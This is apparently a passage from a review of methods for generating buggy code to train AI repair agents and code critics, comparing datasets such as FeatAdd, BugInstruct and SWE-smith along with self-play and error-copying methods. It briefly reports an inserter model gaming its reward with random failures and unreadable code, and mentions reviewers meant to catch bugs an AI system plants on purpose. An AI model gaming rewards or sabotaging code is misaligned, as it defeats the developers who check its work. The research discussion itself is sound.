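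A language model sorted the bugs into ten types. FeatAdd bugs were spread most evenly across these types, and Sonwane and colleagues describe their distribution as similar to that of bugs from human-written code. Most BugInstruct bugs were of two types: inconsistent or outdated stored data, and unintended changes to data shared by several parts of a program. SWE-smith, an earlier dataset of bugs inserted by rules and language models, contained disproportionately many bugs in logic and conditions.

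The narrow range of BugInstruct bugs may come from the prompt rather than from the intention to insert a bug. The prompt suggested five kinds of bug, all involving shared or changing data. The sorting of bugs by type was also imperfect. The published example of a bug in copying or sharing data is an unrelated complaint about a colour-contrast test.

The next table compares these bugs with the real issues in SWE-bench Verified, a test set of 500 problems reported in public projects. All the solve rates come from the same agent software.

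| | Real issues | SWE-smith | BugInstruct | FeatAdd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average files changed | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| Average net lines added | 5.6 | −3.2 | 12.4 | 415.9 |
| Solved by Claude Sonnet 4 | 66.9% | 65.9% | 54.6% | 41.4% |
| Solved by GPT-5 | 65.7% | 77.5% | 67.8% | 53.4% |
| Solved by GPT-4o, a 2024 model | 29.3% | 29.4% | 13.4% | 18.5% |

FeatAdd bugs are less similar in size to the real issues than the deliberately inserted bugs are. About half of the files the agent touched were new, and about half of the lines it changed were documentation. GPT-4o solved more of the FeatAdd bugs than of the BugInstruct bugs, although Sonwane and colleagues describe FeatAdd bugs as the hardest for all three models.

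A low solve rate can also mean that the task is faulty. In one published example, the agent added a source of technology-related data to Faker, a library that generates fake data for testing. An existing test compared the available sources with a fixed list and failed, so the generated bug report describes an "unexpected provider". In another example, a test failed with a message that began "congrats, you improved a contrast!", with instructions to update the stored values. A developer would update both tests and keep the code. A critic trained on such examples would learn to flag working features as bugs.

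Sonwane and colleagues compared the bugs as training data. They first trained Qwen3-32B on 5,621 successful repairs by Claude Sonnet 4, then trained copies of this model on about 1,200 further repairs, using bugs from a different source for each copy. One source, R2E-Gym, recreates old bugs by reversing developers' changes.

| Source of the further repairs | Real issues solved |
|---|---|
| None | 49.9% |
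| BugInstruct | 49.9% |
| SWE-smith | 50.5% |
| R2E-Gym | 50.7% |
| FeatAdd | 51.9% |

FeatAdd's lead over BugInstruct is about ten issues out of 500, averaged over three runs. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the same training on FeatAdd repairs slightly lowered the score, from 41.1% to 40.4%, though reinforcement learning on FeatAdd bugs raised it to 42.2%. These results suggest only weakly that accidental bugs make better training data.

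Two of the paper's headline figures need correcting. The abstract gives 54.6% as the best score for both model sizes, but the results tables give 45.3% for the smaller one. The paper also claims better results from half as much data, but the abstract compares 1,200 FeatAdd repairs with 3,000 others, while the introduction compares them with 2,300. The detailed comparison above uses sets of equal size, so it tests the quality of the bugs, not whether less data is enough.

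Once a project is set up, producing each new bug only requires running the agent and the tests. But better agents break fewer tests, so the supply of bugs may shrink as agents improve. Sonwane and colleagues suggest having the model being trained add the features itself. This would also help a critic, because the errors would come from the model whose work it will review.

### Bugs built from failed repairs

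*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a single 32-billion-parameter model that inserts bugs into real projects and learns to repair them. When simply told to insert a bug, the model tended to make superficial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0. Telling it to remove whole sections of code while keeping the project runnable worked better. The best results came from alternating this instruction with one to undo past changes recorded in the project's history. Some of those changes were bug fixes, so undoing them can bring back natural errors.

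The model also gets new bugs from its own failed repairs. Suppose the inserted bug is the `<` that keeps touching intervals apart, and the model repairs it by writing

```python
        if merged and start < merged[-1][1] + 1:
```

The attempted repair works for whole numbers, but it wrongly joins an interval that ends at 3 to one that starts at 3.5. If a test catches the mistake, the code with the failed repair becomes a new task. Wei and colleagues call the result a *higher-order bug* and compare it to the bugs that developers write unintentionally. The mistake in the repair is natural, but it exists only because somebody inserted a bug first. A failed repair can also leave the original bug in place. The researchers stop after one round of failed repairs because further rounds would be more likely to produce bugs they already have.

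After this training, the model's solve rate rose by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 points on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set. It stayed ahead of a version trained on issue descriptions and tests that people had written or selected. People reported the issues in both test sets, so these results are evidence that practice on self-made bugs can help an agent repair natural ones. No experiment removes only the higher-order bugs, so their contribution is unknown.

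The difficulty of the bugs seems to have mattered less than their type. The inserter received the most reward when few of eight repair attempts succeeded, much as SPC's inserter was rewarded for fooling the critic. Rewarding difficulty this way was only negligibly better than rewarding every valid bug equally. Wei and colleagues suggest that a single success rate is too noisy for the inserter to learn what makes a bug useful.

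The method takes a lot of computing power. A standard training run used 512 Nvidia H100 processors, 448 of them to generate attempts. Comparisons between versions are also uncertain. Wei and colleagues put the typical standard error on SWE-bench Verified at about 2 percentage points, which is about the size of FeatAdd's lead over BugInstruct, although averaging over three runs makes that comparison somewhat more reliable.

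In *SWE-growth*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) use the repair agent's failures to train the inserter. Before each round, they collect records of the tasks that this agent, called the *student*, failed to solve. They then construct new bugs, for example by reversing developers' accepted changes, and train the inserter only on those that break the intended tests and leave the other specified tests passing.

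The inserter is rewarded for bugs the student can learn from. In a trial with 63 inserted bugs, the student failed all four attempts on 47 and solved 3 every time. Only the remaining 13 gave the mix of successes and failures that this kind of reinforcement learning requires. A stronger model, the *teacher*, solved 17 of the 47 at least once, so the student could imitate its repairs. A bug therefore earns a reward if the student always fails and the teacher succeeds at least half the time, or if the student sometimes succeeds but less often than the teacher.

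Starting from 101 issues, this training raised the student's score on SWE-bench Pro from 27.7% to 31.7%. A version of Wei and colleagues' method reached 29.1% with the same student, or 29.9% with the teacher's repairs added. The 31.7% and 29.9% runs differ in both the selection of training bugs and the inserter's reward, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of training the inserter on the student's failures.

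These failures may also be the wrong ones for training a critic. SWE-growth looks for bugs that the student cannot repair, which are not necessarily bugs it would write. A model might never confuse `<` with `<=` in its own code and still fail to find that mistake in a large project.

### Keeping the inserter close to a reference set

An inserter that only has to make a test fail can learn to insert bugs nobody would write. For example, it could make the interval function drop its last result whenever the input has exactly five intervals. Wei and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the inserter adds code that fails at random and then makes the whole project unreadable. They recommend having the inserter work from varied real projects and limiting how far training moves it from its original instructions.

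Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, observed such a drift. They trained one 7-billion-parameter model to insert and repair bugs in short programs, then tested its repairs on bugs from four sources:

- annotators made one to four small edits to a correct program;
- annotators edited a wrong program by GPT-5 mini and kept it wrong;
- Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote a wrong program while trying to solve the task;
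- gpt-oss-20b, a stronger model, did the same.

Only the last two sources consist entirely of natural errors. All four cover the same 127 tasks with the same tests, so differences between the sources cannot come from the tasks.

With ordinary self-play, the repair rate on these bugs rose at first and later fell, most clearly on the bugs that annotators had made or edited. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues added 900 reference bugs from the same four sources, taken from the training tasks. The model practised repairing these bugs along with its own. The inserter also earned more when its edits resembled the reference bugs:

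reward = basic reward + *λ* × (similarity − recent average similarity).

The basic reward favours bugs that the model repairs in some attempts but not all. A second model helps measure similarity by turning each edit into a list of numbers, which is compared with the nearest reference edits. The weight *λ* controls how much similarity counts, and the researchers cap similarity's effect so that it does not outweigh the test results.

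Choi and colleagues report each gain both in percentage points and as a relative increase, from which the approximate repair rates follow.

| Bugs in the test | Ordinary self-play | With reference bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Natural errors by the two models | 11% | 22% |
| Bugs that annotators made or edited | 48% | 51% |

The repair rate on natural errors doubled. Part of this gain probably comes from training on natural errors made by the same two models. Another version, trained on the same reference bugs but with an untrained inserter, did worse overall, so training the inserter appears to have helped too.

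The difference between the rows matters more for critics. On the same tasks, the model trained by ordinary self-play repaired bugs inserted by annotators about four times as often as natural errors. An annotator makes a small edit to a correct program, while a model that misunderstood the task may have written a program that is wrong throughout. Bugs that are easier to repair are not necessarily easier to detect, but the result is a reason not to judge a critic mainly on small edits to correct code.

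Similarity is also an imperfect measure of realism. The researchers describe a natural error by comparing a model's wrong program with a human-written solution, and the two will differ in style as well as correctness. An inserter could therefore earn some of the extra reward by imitating the model's style without making the kind of mistake the model makes.

### Copying labelled errors into successful work

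If people have already labelled some natural errors, a language model can use them as patterns for new ones. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *CORRECT* for records of several agents working together on a task. They looked for the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. Such labels are scarce. Experts spent more than 30 hours labelling fewer than 200 records for the existing Who&When dataset, and their disagreement rates exceeded 50%.

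The procedure has three stages:

1. The researchers collect records of successful work, along with a smaller set of failed records in which people have marked the error.
2. They pair each successful record with the most similar failed one. A language model reads both and plans where a comparable error would fit.
3. GPT-5 rewrites the message at that point to include the error, keeping the agent's style.

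If an agent in a failed record searched for a university paper but never opened the document, the model might find a similar search in a successful record and make the agent stop at the search results, so the exact location of the error is known. This method produced more than 2,000 records and used over 3 billion tokens, or roughly 1.5 million per record.

Four people judged an equal mixture of copied and natural errors to test whether the copied ones looked natural. They took 47.1% of the copied errors for natural ones and correctly recognised 42.3% of the natural ones, so they were about as accurate as guessing. Yu and colleagues also report that all the labellers took 52.9% of the copied errors for natural ones. This conflicts with the 47.1% figure, since the overall rate could not then have been below 52.9%. The paper also refers to both four and five labellers, so the exact figures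 deserve little weight.

Even a reliable result would show only that people cannot tell inserted errors from natural ones. A model may still find traces that people miss, as the largest classifiers may have done with CriticGPT's inserted bugs. A copied error may also leave the final answer unchanged. Yu and colleagues separate records where this happened from those where the error changed the answer, but an error that changed nothing does not fit their own definition of the mistake that caused a failure.

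CORRECT detects errors by giving an existing language model short descriptions of similar past errors. It does not train the model, so it does not show whether training on copied errors transfers to natural ones. The descriptions raised GPT-5's accuracy in finding the exact faulty step from 8.6% to 17.2% on one part of Who&When, but they came from natural errors in that dataset.

The same experiments suggest that a model may learn little from a small set of natural errors. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on one part of Who&When and tested it on the other, then repeated the experiment with the parts swapped. The trained model found 3.5% of the faulty steps in one test and 18.9% in the other, compared with 3.5% and 19.1% for the untrained model. Copying is meant to enlarge such a collection, but nobody has yet tested a detector trained on the enlarged collection against natural errors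 in these records.

### Keeping wrong answers as they are

Where tests or known answers exist, developers can skip inserting errors and instead have a model solve many tasks, check the results and keep the failures, as Choi and colleagues did for their two sets of natural errors. If they also keep the correct answers, in their original proportion, the critic trains at a realistic base rate, which the older bug detectors reached only through a second phase of training on real bugs.

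The most direct evidence for this approach comes from Yang and colleagues' table-reading study, where training on natural errors transferred more reliably than training on inserted ones. A language model supplied the labels, so no person had to find each mistake.

The number of answers developers need to collect natural errors depends on how often the model fails. If it gets 5% of its answers wrong, they need about 20 answers for each error, or about 200,000 for 10,000 errors. Failures are also more common on tasks that are hard for the model, and a critic of similar ability may be unable to tell what went wrong in them, whereas an inserter can put an error into a task of any difficulty.

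OpenAI's deployed code reviewer constantly encounters natural errors. It handles more than 100,000 external pull requests a day, according to ZenML's *Deploying Agentic Code Review at Scale with GPT-5 Codex* (2025), a summary of the company's account. Trębacz reports that the reviewer does much better when it can read the whole project than when it sees only the proposed change. CriticGPT's single-file training programs could not teach a critic to find errors that depend on code in other files.

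The same Codex model writes and reviews code, so it may miss its own errors during review. Failed tests can expose these errors because test results do not depend on the model's judgement.

Trębacz also wants code review to find severe bugs that an AI system introduces on purpose, which ordinary attempts to solve a task would rarely produce. For that use, a bug deliberately hidden in working code may be a more realistic training example than a natural failure.

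### What an accidental error leaves unknown

Accidental errors are more natural than inserted ones, but nobody records where they are or why they are wrong. CriticGPT's training used inserted errors mainly to have that record.

| Source of the error | What is known at once | What somebody still has to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor's insertion | The edited line and why it is wrong | Whether the original code had other errors |
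| Feature that breaks a test | The failing test and everything the agent changed | Which change caused the failure, and whether the test is outdated |
| Failed repair | The inserted bug and the attempted repair | Whether the old bug, the repair or both cause the failure |
| Copied natural error | The altered step and the error it imitates | Whether the error changed the outcome |
| Naturally wrong answer | The failing test or the wrong result | Where the answer went wrong and why |

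A failing test usually shows a symptom. In the calendar example, it would show that touching intervals stay separate, but the cause could be anywhere in the changes to three files. The reports the language model wrote for BugPilot are sometimes even vaguer. In one, the model wrote that several examples in a project's documentation fail their checks and suggested that "there may be an issue" with their formatting. A rater could not tell from that description whether a critique had found the cause.

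Developers can recover some of the missing information automatically. For each inserted bug, Wei and colleagues restore the changed files one at a time and run the tests. They keep the bug only if each restoration makes at least one failing test pass, which confirms that every changed file contributes to the failure. The same check could narrow down the source of an accidental bug, but it identifies files rather than lines and can miss a fault that two files cause independently.

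A successful repair gives a more precise clue, because the lines it changes often show where the error was. A language model could draft a description of the bug from the repair, and a person could check it, which would take less work than finding the error from scratch. But a repair can also hide the cause, for example by removing the new feature. The bugs described this way would also tend to be easier ones, because a bug that no attempt repairs would have no description unless a person found the cause. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded in only 41.4% of its attempts on FeatAdd bugs.
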